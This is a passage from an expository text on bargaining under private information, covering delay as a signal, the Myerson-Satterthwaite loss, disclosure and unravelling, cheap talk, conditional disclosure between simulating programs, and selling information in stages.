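With values of 3 and 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the wait is 5.1 years. Waiting reduces the present value of the low-value buyer's gain from 0.5 to 0.3, but paying the opening price of 1.5 would mean a loss. A low-value buyer waits even when the opening price is below their value. If the values are 3 and 2, accepting 1.5 would bring a gain of 0.5, while waiting 2.9 years to pay 1 brings a gain worth 0.75 today.

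Delay works as a signal because, as in screening, buyers with more to gain lose more by waiting, while a dollar off the price is worth the same to every buyer. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) adds running costs, such as a negotiator's hourly fee, that don't depend on the buyer's value. Unless one side has much lower running costs, high-value buyers then accept at once and buyers with intermediate values wait. Buyers with the lowest values leave immediately because negotiating would cost them more than they could gain.

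### Why frequent offers do not shorten the wait

The formula describes the limit of very quick replies, so the time between offers doesn't appear in it. If the players had to leave at least a week between offers, the wait in the first example would be 5.12 years instead of 5.11. The high-value buyer compares two prices and the time between them, so the number of offers that could fit into that time makes no difference.

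This result depends on the seller being unable to reach the buyer during the wait. Once the buyer has committed to waiting five years, the seller knows that the buyer's value is 1, and both would gain by trading immediately at 0.5. But if the seller could make that offer, a high-value buyer would also start a long wait to receive it, so starting one would no longer show that the buyer's value is low.

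Ausubel and colleagues describe bargaining in which the same two players alternate offers at fixed intervals and the seller doesn't interpret unexpected moves as signs of a high value. As in the silence theorem, neither type of buyer makes a serious offer until the seller's price has come down. When the intervals are short, even the first price is close to 0.5. The table compares the two sets of rules when 60% of buyers have the high value.

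| Expected payoff | Short, fixed intervals | Buyer chooses the wait |
|---|---|---|
| High-value buyer | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Low-value buyer | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Seller | 0.50 | 1.02 |

Both types of buyer do worse when they can choose how long to wait. A high-value buyer can no longer conceal their type, and a low-value buyer has to wait because the seller assumes anyone who replies quickly has a high value.

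### When the separating equilibrium exists

The seller could instead open with $l/2$, which both types would accept at once. If $\pi$ is the probability of a high value, asking for $h/2$ earns the seller more only if

$$\pi\,\frac{h}{2}+(1-\pi)\,e^{-rT}\,\frac{l}{2}>\frac{l}{2}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \pi>\frac{l}{2h}$$

More than a sixth of buyers must have the high value if the two values are 3 and 1, and more than a third if they are 3 and 2. Ausubel and colleagues report that under Admati and Perry's restriction on beliefs, the separating equilibrium is unique if high values are likely enough. For intermediate probabilities there are several equilibria, and if high values are rare, the seller opens with the low price and there is no delay.

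Waiting also works as a signal when the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By Cramton's formulas, the seller opens at 0.375 and buyers with values above 0.75 accept. A buyer with a lower value $b$ waits for a time $\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{0.75}{b}$ and then offers $b/2$. At a discount rate $r$ of 10% a year, a buyer with a value of 0.3 waits 9.2 years. The seller earns 0.1875 on average, compared with 0.25 for a seller who can commit to a fixed price and almost nothing under the Coase conjecture.

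Three quarters of buyers refuse the first offer in this example. Ausubel and colleagues note that the standard signalling model always predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations, far more often than unions strike. They add that a fixed cost of starting a dispute could lower the predicted rate to any level.

### When both sides hide their values

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1984) studies a game in which only the seller makes offers and neither side knows the other's value. A low-value seller is in a hurry and names a serious price, which reveals the seller's value. A high-value seller stalls by naming a price that no buyer would accept. In Cramton's example, the seller's value lies between 0 and 1, the buyer's lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.75 per round. Sellers with values below 0.52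 reveal them in the first round, those with values up to 0.67 in the second, and those up to 0.80 in the third. By the end of the fifth round, every seller's value has been revealed.

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, at least 32% of the possible gains are lost, and the loss grows as offers become more frequent. Ausubel and Deneckere proved in 1992 that the expected probability of trade in such equilibria falls to zero as the time between offers approaches zero. A seller who reveals a value near zero earns almost nothing, because the Coase conjecture then applies. Such a seller would much rather pass for one with a higher value, and only an extremely long delay before higher-value sellers trade can prevent this.

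Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, avoided this collapse by using Admati and Perry's rules and letting either side speak first. At the start both sides stay silent. The more eager trader eventually makes an offer, and its timing reveals that trader's value. The other accepts at once or waits, as in the one-sided game, and then makes a counteroffer that the first accepts. With uniform values and quick replies, a seller with value $s$ below one half speaks at time

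$$-\frac{4}{3r}\ln(1-2s)$$

unless the buyer has already spoken. A buyer with value $b$ above one half speaks when a seller with value $1-b$ would. The table assumes a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Seller's value | Years before the seller speaks | Opening price | Buyers who accept at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.425 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
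| 0.4 | 21.5 | 0.475 | 0.55 to 0.60 |

Suppose the seller's value is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.4. After three years of silence, the seller knows that the buyer's value is below 0.9, because a buyer with a higher value would have spoken by then. The seller asks for 0.40. The buyer refuses, waits another 6.9 years and offers 0.25, which the seller accepts. If there is nothing to gain from trade, one of them eventually infers this from the other's silence and leaves.

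The opening phase resembles a war of attrition, except that the players with the most to gain from a deal give in first.

Every worthwhile trade happens in the end, but the delay uses up 44% of the possible gains. The best one-shot procedure loses only 16%. Sellers with values above 0.57 nevertheless prefer the slow process, since the one-shot procedure often leaves them with no trade. Cramton finds that, at a discount rate of 10% a year, shortening the minimum time between offers from a day to an hour or a minute changes payoffs by less than 0.1%.

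### The loss that no procedure can avoid

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss is unavoidable in this setting. Ausubel and colleagues give a short proof. In the procedure they consider, both sides report their values and trade whenever the buyer's is higher. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying.

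However, each side now collects the entire gain from trade, so an outsider must add that amount whenever they trade. With values uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6. The outsider could try to recover it by charging entry fees, but a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 expect to gain nothing from the procedure and would not pay. Any other procedure that always produces the efficient trade must give each type the same expected payoff, apart from a fixed amount such as a fee, so it leaves the same deficit.

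The argument fails if both sides know that trade is worthwhile. Suppose the seller's value lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 1 and 2. Even the least eager buyer and seller each expect to gain 0.5 from the procedure, so charging each of them a fee of 0.5 would cover the average subsidy, which is 1 in this case. A fixed price of 1 would work equally well.

The theorem covers delay because both sides discount the future. If they discount at 10% a year, trading in 5.1 years is worth as much to each as a 60% chance of trading today at the same price. Any bargaining process, however many rounds it has, is therefore equivalent to some one-shot procedure with lotteries, so the theorem applies to it. The loss can come from missed trades, delayed trades or both. It comes entirely from missed trades in the best one-shot procedure and entirely from delay in Cramton's 1992 equilibrium.

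The theorem doesn't explain all the delay in these models. In Admati and Perry's game with values of 3 and 1, trade is always worthwhile, and a fixed price of 0.5 would lose nothing. The delay comes from the rules and from the seller's attempt to charge high-value buyers more. The theorem also doesn't explain why Cramton's traders lose 44% instead of 16%. Ausubel and Deneckere proved in 1993 that when one side makes all the offers, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the 16% loss.

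### Private information about patience

Delay can be very short when the only secret is how patient a player is. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) considers a player 1 who doesn't know whether player 2 is patient or impatient. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, there is typically only one equilibrium, which depends on how likely player 1 thinks it is that player 2 is patient.

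Suppose, as in the first examples of dividing a cake, that player 1's discount factor is 0.9, while player 2's is either 0.9 (patient) or 0.8 (impatient). If player 2's factor were known, player 1 would get 53% against a patient player 2 and 71% against an impatient one. *Information Collection in Bargaining* (Li, 2008) gives equations for Rubinstein's model when player 1 doesn't know which type player 2 is. By these equations, player 1 asks for 53% if the chance that player 2 is impatient is below about 66%, and both types accept. If the chance is 80%, player 1 asks for 64%. An impatient player 2 accepts, but a patient one refuses and offers player 1 55% in the next period, which player 1 accepts.

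If player 1 knew that player 2 was patient, player 2 would have to offer only 47%. The patient player can't wait longer because the interval between offers is fixed, so they offer more and keep only 45%. An impatient player would gain nothing by copying this offer, because 45% one period later is worth 36% to them now, which is what player 1's first offer gives them. Bargaining ends by the second period, so the delay disappears as the periods become shorter. Long delays to signal patience require a further assumption, such as the obstinate types in Abreu and colleagues' model, which postpone their first demand.

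### How the other side reads an unexpected move

All these results depend on what a player infers from an act that no one chooses in equilibrium. In the first example, the seller might believe that any buyer who waits less than eight years has a high value. A low-value buyer would then wait eight years, since even that is better than paying 1.5. Admati and Perry rule out such beliefs with a restriction that Ausubel and colleagues compare to forward induction, where players interpret an unexpected act by asking who could have hoped to gain from it. A high-value buyer would lose by waiting six years, even if the seller then believed they had a low value. The seller should therefore conclude that a buyer who waits six years has a low value, so a low-value buyer doesn't need to wait eight.

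This reply is fairly convincing when there are two types and one informed player. Cramton acknowledges that when both sides have private values, the 1992 equilibrium is one of a continuum of equilibria, and he presents it only as one form that rational behaviour may take.

Some restrictions on beliefs create new problems. Rubinstein assumes that once player 1 is certain of player 2's type, nothing can change player 1's mind. Suppose a seller with a value of 0.4 speaks too early by mistake, and the buyer concludes that the seller's value is 0.1. A buyer with a value of 0.5 might then offer 0.3, and under Rubinstein's assumption the seller couldn't get an acceptable price. Cramton instead lets the seller correct the mistake by delaying the next offer.

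Separation in Admati and Perry's model depends on the buyer's power to keep the seller from making offers while the buyer waits, as well as on beliefs. Ausubel and Deneckere proposed a way of choosing among equilibria that selects full separation in Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers. But in bargaining with fixed intervals between offers, where the buyer lacks this power, the same method selects the equilibrium in which the two types of buyer make identical offers.

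### Refusing contact

That power is the most doubtful part of the theory. A buyer can ignore a telephone, but a seller can often advertise a lower price. Cramton replies that the seller may choose not to, because improving an offer before getting an answer may look weak, and the buyer may then hold out for further concessions. But Cramton admits that similar arguments about reputation can support a vast number of other equilibria, so they don't single out this one. Cramton also cites work by Perry and Philip Reny (1989) on bargaining rules without this restriction, and argues that only experiments and field data can show whether signalling or screening better predicts how negotiators behave.

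Admati and Perry's rules also prevent the seller from leaving during the wait. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that letting the seller leave and sell on the spot market can make the seller worse off. Suppose that, in the first example, the seller could get 0.4 on the spot market. A payment of 0.5 after 5.1 years is worth only 0.3 today, so the seller would leave, and a low-value buyer could ask for a wait of at most 2.2 years. But a high-value buyer would also wait that long to pay 0.5 instead of 1.5. High-value buyers therefore can't all accept the opening price, and those sales provided most of the seller's profit.

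## Proving, claiming and keeping silent

In Admati and Perry's model, a low-value buyer waits five years because the seller would not believe a mere statement that the value is low. A buyer who could document the low value would not need to wait. Hard evidence is information that a player can either prove by showing it or hide, such as the result of a medical test. Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can verify and that doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff. A player with hard evidence can keep silent but can't lie, so the other side must infer what silence means.

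### How silence can reveal everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a player who can prove something may be forced to do so. Suppose a good is worth 1, 2 or 3 to buyers, with equal probability. The seller knows the value and can prove it. Buyers compete, so they pay the good's expected value given what they know.

| Goods whose sellers stay silent | Price without proof | Who gains by showing proof |
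|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | The seller of a 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | The seller of a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

If every seller kept silent, buyers would pay 2, and a seller whose good is worth 3 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's good to be worth 1 or 2 and pay 1.5, so a seller whose good is worth 2 would prove it too. Buyers would then conclude that a silent seller's good is worth 1. Economists call this reasoning unravelling. It works with any number of quality levels, because the best good in a mixed group is always worth more than the group's average.

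The players can work through this whole chain of reasoning before the first offer, so hard evidence should bring information out at once. But each step depends on assumptions. The best seller speaks up because proof costs nothing and looking better always brings a higher price. Buyers pay less when a seller is silent because they know that every seller has proof and they take into account which sellers have already spoken. If any of these assumptions fails, some players may be able to stay silent without revealing what they know.

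### Why some players still hide evidence

In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped the premise that everyone has evidence. Suppose only half of the sellers in the example have proof, and the others can't show that they have none. Sellers who can prove a value of 2 or 3 still do so, but a seller with proof that the good is worth 1 can hide among those without proof. Three quarters of silent sellers have no proof and goods worth 2 on average, while the other quarter are hiding proof of a value of 1. Buyers therefore pay 1.75 for an unproven good. Sellers who hide bad news gain at the expense of honest sellers without evidence. If 90% of sellers had proof, buyers would pay only 1.25 for an unproven good.

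Costs can also stop the chain, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s, but only if they are large enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full unravelling is an equilibrium if and only if nobody's cost of disclosure exceeds what they gain by not being taken for the worst type. If proof costs 0.3 in the example, nothing changes. If it costs 0.6, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. When they take silence to mean a value of 1, a seller with a good worth 2 pays for proof and keeps 1.4. When they expect such sellers to stay silent, they pay 1.5 without proof, so the seller does better by staying silent. If proof costs more than 1, a seller with a good worth 2 never buys it.

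A third premise fails in many of the bargaining models covered so far. A buyer who faces a price-setting seller gains nothing by proving exactly what the good is worth to them, because the seller will then charge that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies games like this, where the informed player can prove any true statement, however vague. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the good costs the seller nothing, and the seller makes a single offer. All three rows of the table are then equilibria.

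| What buyers prove | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| A range: 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.125 to 0.25 and so on | Bottom of the range | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| The exact value | The value itself | 0 | 0.5 |

Each of these patterns holds because the seller is suspicious. If a buyer says anything unexpected, the seller assumes the highest value consistent with the evidence and charges that much, so the buyer gains nothing by departing from the pattern. Proving a range helps both sides because buyers with low values can now trade. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.3 proves that it lies between 0.25 and 0.5 and pays 0.25, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 can't prove the same range.

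Ali and colleagues prove that this variety is general. Under their assumptions, equilibria of the disclosure game can come as close as one likes to any pair of average payoffs that the two sides could reach if the informed player committed in advance to a rule for revealing information. This holds even though no one in the game can commit. The theory therefore doesn't predict how much a buyer will reveal to a price-setting seller. The same problem arises in the debate over whether insurers may use genetic tests that customers choose to disclose. Ali and colleagues find that allowing disclosure can make customers better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium.

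### Finding proof while bargaining

In these models the players disclose once, before any offer. Eső and Wallace (2016), in *Persuasion and Pricing*, let evidence arrive during the negotiation. In their simplest version, a good is either valuable or worthless, and at first neither side knows which. A valuable good is worth 1 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, who can salvage that much if there is no deal. The seller makes all the offers until a fixed deadline and meanwhile looks for proof of the good's value, such as a document establishing an antique's origin.

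A seller who finds proof that the good is valuable shows it and sells for 1. A seller who learns that the good is worthless says nothing, so the buyer can't tell this seller from one who has found nothing, as in Dye's model.

Suppose the good is valuable with probability 0.5 and the seller finds proof at a rate of 0.2, whether the good is valuable or not. After a silence of length $t$, the buyer's belief that the good is valuable is

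$$\beta(t)=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,e^{0.2t}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2t}}$$

The buyer's probability that the good is valuable falls from 50% to 45% after one unit of time and to 27% after five. A seller who has found nothing still puts the probability at 50%, because proof is equally hard to find whether or not the good is valuable. The buyer grows suspicious even of this seller, who can't prove that they have nothing to hide.

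This gap produces delay. An uninformed seller always has the option of holding out until the deadline $T$ and selling only if proof turns up. If the good is valuable, this brings 1 with proof and 0.5 without. At time $t$, and with no discounting, the option is worth

$$V(t)=0.5-0.25\,e^{-0.2(T-t)}$$

Near the deadline there is little time to find proof, and $V$ falls towards 0.25. If the deadline is more than about 5.5 units away at the start, the buyer's belief will have fallen even lower by then. So there is a last moment when the most the buyer would pay, $\beta(t)$, still covers what the seller could expect from holding out. The two settle at this moment if no proof has appeared. If they missed it, no later price would suit both an uninformed buyer and an uninformed seller.

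They don't settle earlier because the seller expects to do better by waiting for that moment. If the deadline is 6, for example, the buyer would pay at most 0.45 at time 1, while an uninformed seller expects about 0.46 from waiting because they might find proof first and sell for 1. The buyer also considers this possibility but thinks it less likely. The problem exists even at the first offer, because the seller could already have found something and hidden it.

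| Deadline | Settlement date | Price | Chance that the seller proves the good valuable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1% |

The negotiators settle sooner when they have more time. A later deadline gives the seller more chances to find proof, so the seller will settle only at a higher price. The buyer will pay that price only at the beginning, because the buyer's belief depends on how long the seller has been silent and not on the deadline. At time 2.6, for example, the buyer will pay 0.37. That is just enough for a seller who has until 6, but a seller who has until 10 could expect 0.44 from holding out.

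By the same reasoning, a seller with a higher salvage value settles earlier. A seller who is better at finding proof also settles earlier, both for this reason and because silence from a skilled searcher is more suspicious. Delay causes no loss in this example, since neither side discounts the future and the good always changes hands. With a little discounting, delay does cause a loss, which is smaller when the horizon is longer.

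In the full model, the buyer can also find proof. The buyer shows evidence that the good is worthless and hides evidence that it is valuable, which is the opposite of what the seller does. The seller uses the time before settlement to screen for buyers who are hiding evidence. In one example, each side finds proof at a rate of 0.05, the deadline is at 22, and the other figures are as before. The seller starts by asking for about 0.54, which only a buyer who privately knows that the good is valuable would pay. The price then falls to 0.46 at about time 3, when every buyer accepts.

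With no deadline, players who don't discount the future never settle and wait for proof. If they discount it even slightly and offers can follow each other quickly enough, they settle immediately. Eső and Wallace assume that evidence is always conclusive and that the seller makes every offer, and they select the equilibrium that is best for an uninformed seller. The prediction that more time means less delay could be tested on real negotiations, but a test would have to separate this effect from the other effects of deadlines. In the screening model, for example, a deadline helped the seller keep the price high, while in Eső and Wallace's model an earlier deadline lowers the settlement price.

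### Choosing when to show evidence

A player who has favourable evidence may gain by delaying its disclosure. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a firm that may have private information before related public news arrives. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether the firm has anything to disclose.

For example, a manager might be able to prove that the firm is worth 50, while investors value it at 48 without the proof. Disclosing the proof would fix the price at 50. But market news is due tomorrow, and the manager thinks it is equally likely to move the price without disclosure to 60 or to 36. The manager would stay silent after good news, leaving the price at 60, and disclose after bad news, raising it to 50. Waiting therefore gives an average price of 55 tomorrow, though today's price is 48 instead of 50.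 Disclosure is irreversible, so disclosing today gives up the option of staying silent after good news.

As a result, good market news slows disclosure and bad market news can trigger it immediately. A firm worth 40 stays silent while the market prices silent firms at 48, but discloses once bad news lowers that price to 36. Many firms may therefore announce disappointing results at the same time, even if they learned of them on different dates. Acharya, in a summary under the same title, describes this as an explanation for the finding that earnings warnings cluster within industries while good news does not. There can also be an information blackout before scheduled public news, when no firm discloses anything voluntarily.

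The date of a disclosure can itself be informative. In *Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011), a manager may learn up to two separate facts about a firm over two periods and can show or withhold each one. If the manager shows only one fact in total, the final price is at least as high when it comes out in the second period as when it comes out in the first, even though early disclosure looks more open.

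The reason is what investors infer about the other fact. Suppose that after an early disclosure, they estimate the second fact at 50 on average, counting managers who don't know it. Informed managers would show anything above 50, so those who are hiding something have values below 50. If the first fact comes out late, investors can rule out some of these managers. A manager who knew only the second fact in the first period would have shown it then if it had been above, say, 40, so such a manager can't now be hiding a value between 40 and 50. Ruling out these below-average values raises investors' estimate.

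This model concerns facts that don't change. If conditions change, the age of the evidence also matters. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study conditions that keep switching between good and bad. At a random moment, a player obtains proof of which they are. The player wants others to believe at every moment that conditions are good.

If others can verify the date of the proof, the player shows good evidence at once, because waiting can't make it look fresher. Bad evidence comes out later, when its age makes it less damaging. For example, suppose conditions switch in either direction at a rate of 0.1. Proof that they were bad 3.5 units of time ago leaves a 25% chance that they are good now, and after 7 units the chance is about 38%. Silence looks worse over time, since a player with good evidence would have shown it. The player discloses the bad evidence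 once doing so no longer lowers others' belief that conditions are good.

When evidence has no verifiable date, a player may hold back good evidence to present it later as new. Kolb and Zhou compare this to salespeople who delay closing a ready deal until the next reporting period. If the player is patient enough relative to how optimistic others are at first, some undisclosed good evidence builds up. If bad conditions are permanent, there is an equilibrium in which the player at first shows nothing, then releases old evidence at random times, and finally shows any new evidence immediately. The player can't release all the old evidence at one fixed time, because waiting slightly longer would then make it look new. A rule requiring verifiable dates would speed up disclosure here, even though it wouldn't force anyone to disclose.

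### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling doesn't occur with cheap talk. If sellers couldn't prove quality, a seller with a good worth 1 could just as easily say it was worth 3, and buyers would ignore the claim. But Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that this doesn't justify dismissing all unverifiable statements. Talk doesn't directly affect payoffs, but it does affect them if people act on it. A claim is credible if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

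They use the example of an applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job, and a less able one overwhelmed in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, she would claim to be able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

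Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, between these extremes, vague statements can be credible when precise ones are not. Suppose ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each applicant wants the employer to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The employer can't trust an exact figure, since everyone would add a little. But applicants can truthfully say "low" if their ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The employer would then estimate ability at 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". An applicant at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Anyone below 0.3 would prefer the lower estimate, because the higher one exaggerates their ability by more than they want.

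Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that unverifiable statements can affect the outcome of bargaining, even though every seller wants a high price. This can happen when a statement that worsens the seller's price also makes a deal more likely, and sellers differ in how much they care about each.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found such a trade-off in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of \$100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers might choose different prices because they value their items differently. Suppose a round asking price has a 60% chance of bringing \$90, and a more exact price has a 50% chance of bringing \$100. A seller who values the item at \$20, and keeps it if it doesn't sell, expects \$62 from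 the round price and \$60 from the exact one. For a seller who values it at \$60, the figures are \$78 and \$80. Sellers who value the item below \$40 therefore choose the round price, which truthfully signals that they are willing to accept less, even though any seller could choose it.

Even when talk could be informative, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores every statement. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully and may as well speak at random, in which case the listener is right to ignore what is said. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, because listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Their argument is weaker in bargaining, where people often do have a reason to deceive.

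Talk also tends to convey less than evidence can. Ali and colleagues consider negotiations in which one side proposes a policy and the other, whose preferences are private, can veto it. Steven Matthews showed in 1989 that cheap talk can divide the possible preferences into at most two groups. Equilibria with hard evidence can divide them much more finely.

### Disclosing only if the other side does

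Sometimes a player wants to prove one thing but can't without exposing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) illustrate this in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* with two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a division, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is, but inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

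Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong, so it offers 0.2 of the territory, just enough for a weak country 2 to accept. A strong country 2 refuses and expects 0.5 from the war. If it admitted inspectors, country 1 would raise the offer to 0.5 but would also attack the weak point they revealed. If the attack reduced country 2's payoff by 0.15, it would end up with 0.35, so it prefers to hide its strength and fight.

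Now suppose country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering 0.6 to a strong country 2 and not exploiting the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from fighting a strong opponent. This requires both inspection and country 1's commitment, because without inspection a weak country 2 would claim to be strong, and without the commitment country 1 would exploit what it learned.

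Conditional disclosure adds nothing if unravelling already works. If inspectors could measure the army's strength without finding the weak point, a strong country would invite them in, and refusal would reveal weakness. The condition matters when useful information can't be disclosed without dangerous information. For example, a company may be unable to prove the quality of its technology without revealing how it works.

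The general result in the paper is a folk theorem, like those for durable goods. The players choose devices that can read each other and then decide what to reveal and what to do. In equilibrium, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give every type of every player at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down without revealing their information to it. They can therefore reach every efficient agreement that meets this condition, even in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficient trade. The two results are consistent because Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that players can't verify each other's private information.

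A rule such as "I will disclose my information if you disclose yours" can leave each device waiting for the other. In the basic version of the theorem, each device avoids this by checking whether the others are exactly the ones it expects. If they are, it discloses its information and carries out the agreement. Otherwise, it withholds the information from the player who deviated and punishes that player. But it would also refuse to cooperate with a device that behaved identically to the expected one and differed only in design.

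DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem for computer programs that can read and simulate one another. Their method extends Caspar Oesterheld's strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The simulated program may run its own simulation, and so on, until one of them eventually cooperates unconditionally and ends the chain. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating also means disclosing private information, and a shared random device makes all the programs take the unconditional step together.

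The unconditional step makes the programs slightly exploitable. A player who submits a different program can gain at most

$$\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)$$

where $\bar u$ is the highest payoff available to anyone in the game. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 2% of $\bar u$.

In practice, showing someone a program may reveal the information it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what their disclosure rules allowed. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would erase its contents. They acknowledged in 2022 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and powers of commitment. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so systems from different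 developers might be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for this. The players would also have to choose which of the many possible agreements their programs should carry out, which the folk theorem does not determine.

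## Selling or trading information piece by piece

A dealer who proves that an antique is genuine can charge more for it. An inventor with an unpatented idea has only the information to sell, and showing that the idea is good may mean giving it away. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the paradox that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing.

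In economics, hold-up is a party's refusal to pay for something it has already received. Sellers of most goods can threaten to take them back, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that hold-up arises with information because buyers can't forget what they have learned. If sellers hide their information instead, buyers pay only what such information is worth on average, and sellers with something better leave the market. Unravelling can't keep these sellers in the market, because the proof of quality is the information they want to sell.

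*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of the resulting loss. Suppose an invention is worth 80 with an investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. The investor can take whatever part the inventor reveals without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the other 40 is lost. The paper cites research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

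Arrow treated a piece of information as indivisible. If the seller can divide it, the buyer can pay for each part before seeing it, and the seller can stop if a payment doesn't arrive.

### Selling tests one at a time

*Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies an agent who may or may not be competent to carry out a firm's project. She can prove her competence, but once the firm has seen the proof, it has no reason to pay for it.

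Suppose the firm gains 1 from hiring a competent agent and loses $g$ from hiring an incompetent one. If it believes an agent is competent with probability $p$, it expects to gain $p-(1-p)g$ from hiring her, so it hires her if $p$ is at least $g/(1+g)$. When $g=1$, this threshold is 0.5.

The agent sells tests that a competent person always passes and an incompetent person sometimes fails. Failure proves incompetence and lowers the belief to zero. Since beliefs must average out, a test that raises the belief from $p$ to $q$ after a pass has a probability $p/q$ of ending in a pass. If the firm would have hired the agent anyway, the test is useful only when she fails, because it then saves the firm $g$. The most the firm will pay for the test is therefore

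$$g\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right)=\frac{g(q-p)}{q}$$

The firm pays in advance. The agent then takes the test, because it costs her nothing and refusing would end the payments. Even after the last payment, she gains nothing by refusing.

Let $g=1$ and let the belief start at 0.5. A single conclusive test sells for 0.50. The agent could instead sell a test that raises the belief to 0.71 and then a conclusive one. Each has a 29% chance of exposing her, as the firm sees it, and sells for 0.29. A competent agent passes both and collects 0.59. With $n$ tests that are equally hard to pass in the firm's eyes, she collects $n(1-0.5^{1/n})$, which approaches

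$$\int_{0.5}^{1}\frac{dq}{q}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

| Number of tests | Competent agent collects | Incompetent agent collects on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Very many | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With only one test, both types of agent get the same payment, because the firm pays before learning the result. With several tests, an incompetent agent is likely to fail one of them and lose the later payments. The firm takes this into account and pays more in total to an agent who passes every test.

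These figures apply when delay causes no loss and the agent can charge the full value of each test. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions, so an agent who loses a lot from delay would sell only a few tests.

### Why the first part is free

Now suppose the firm initially thinks the agent has a 20% chance of being competent. It would not hire her, and a conclusive test would be worth 0.20 to it. A competent agent does better by first giving away a test that an incompetent agent would pass one time in four. Passing it raises the firm's belief to 50%. She can then sell a conclusive test for 0.50, or a long series of tests for up to 0.69.

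She can't charge for the first test because the firm gains nothing from it. At a belief of 0.5, hiring her brings the firm zero on average, the same as not hiring her. She could charge for a more demanding first test, but she would earn less overall. For example, a test that raised the belief from 0.2 to 0.6 would sell for 0.07. If she instead gave away a test that raised it to 0.5, she could sell the rest of the increase in small steps for a total of 0.18.

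Free disclosure therefore ends when the firm is just willing to hire. If hiring an incompetent agent cost 3 instead of 1, the firm would hire only if it believed the agent was competent with probability at least 0.75, and a competent agent at that point could collect up to 0.86. An agent whom the firm already trusts has little left to sell, so with $g=1$ and an initial belief of 0.9, she can collect only about 0.11.

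### What a third party adds

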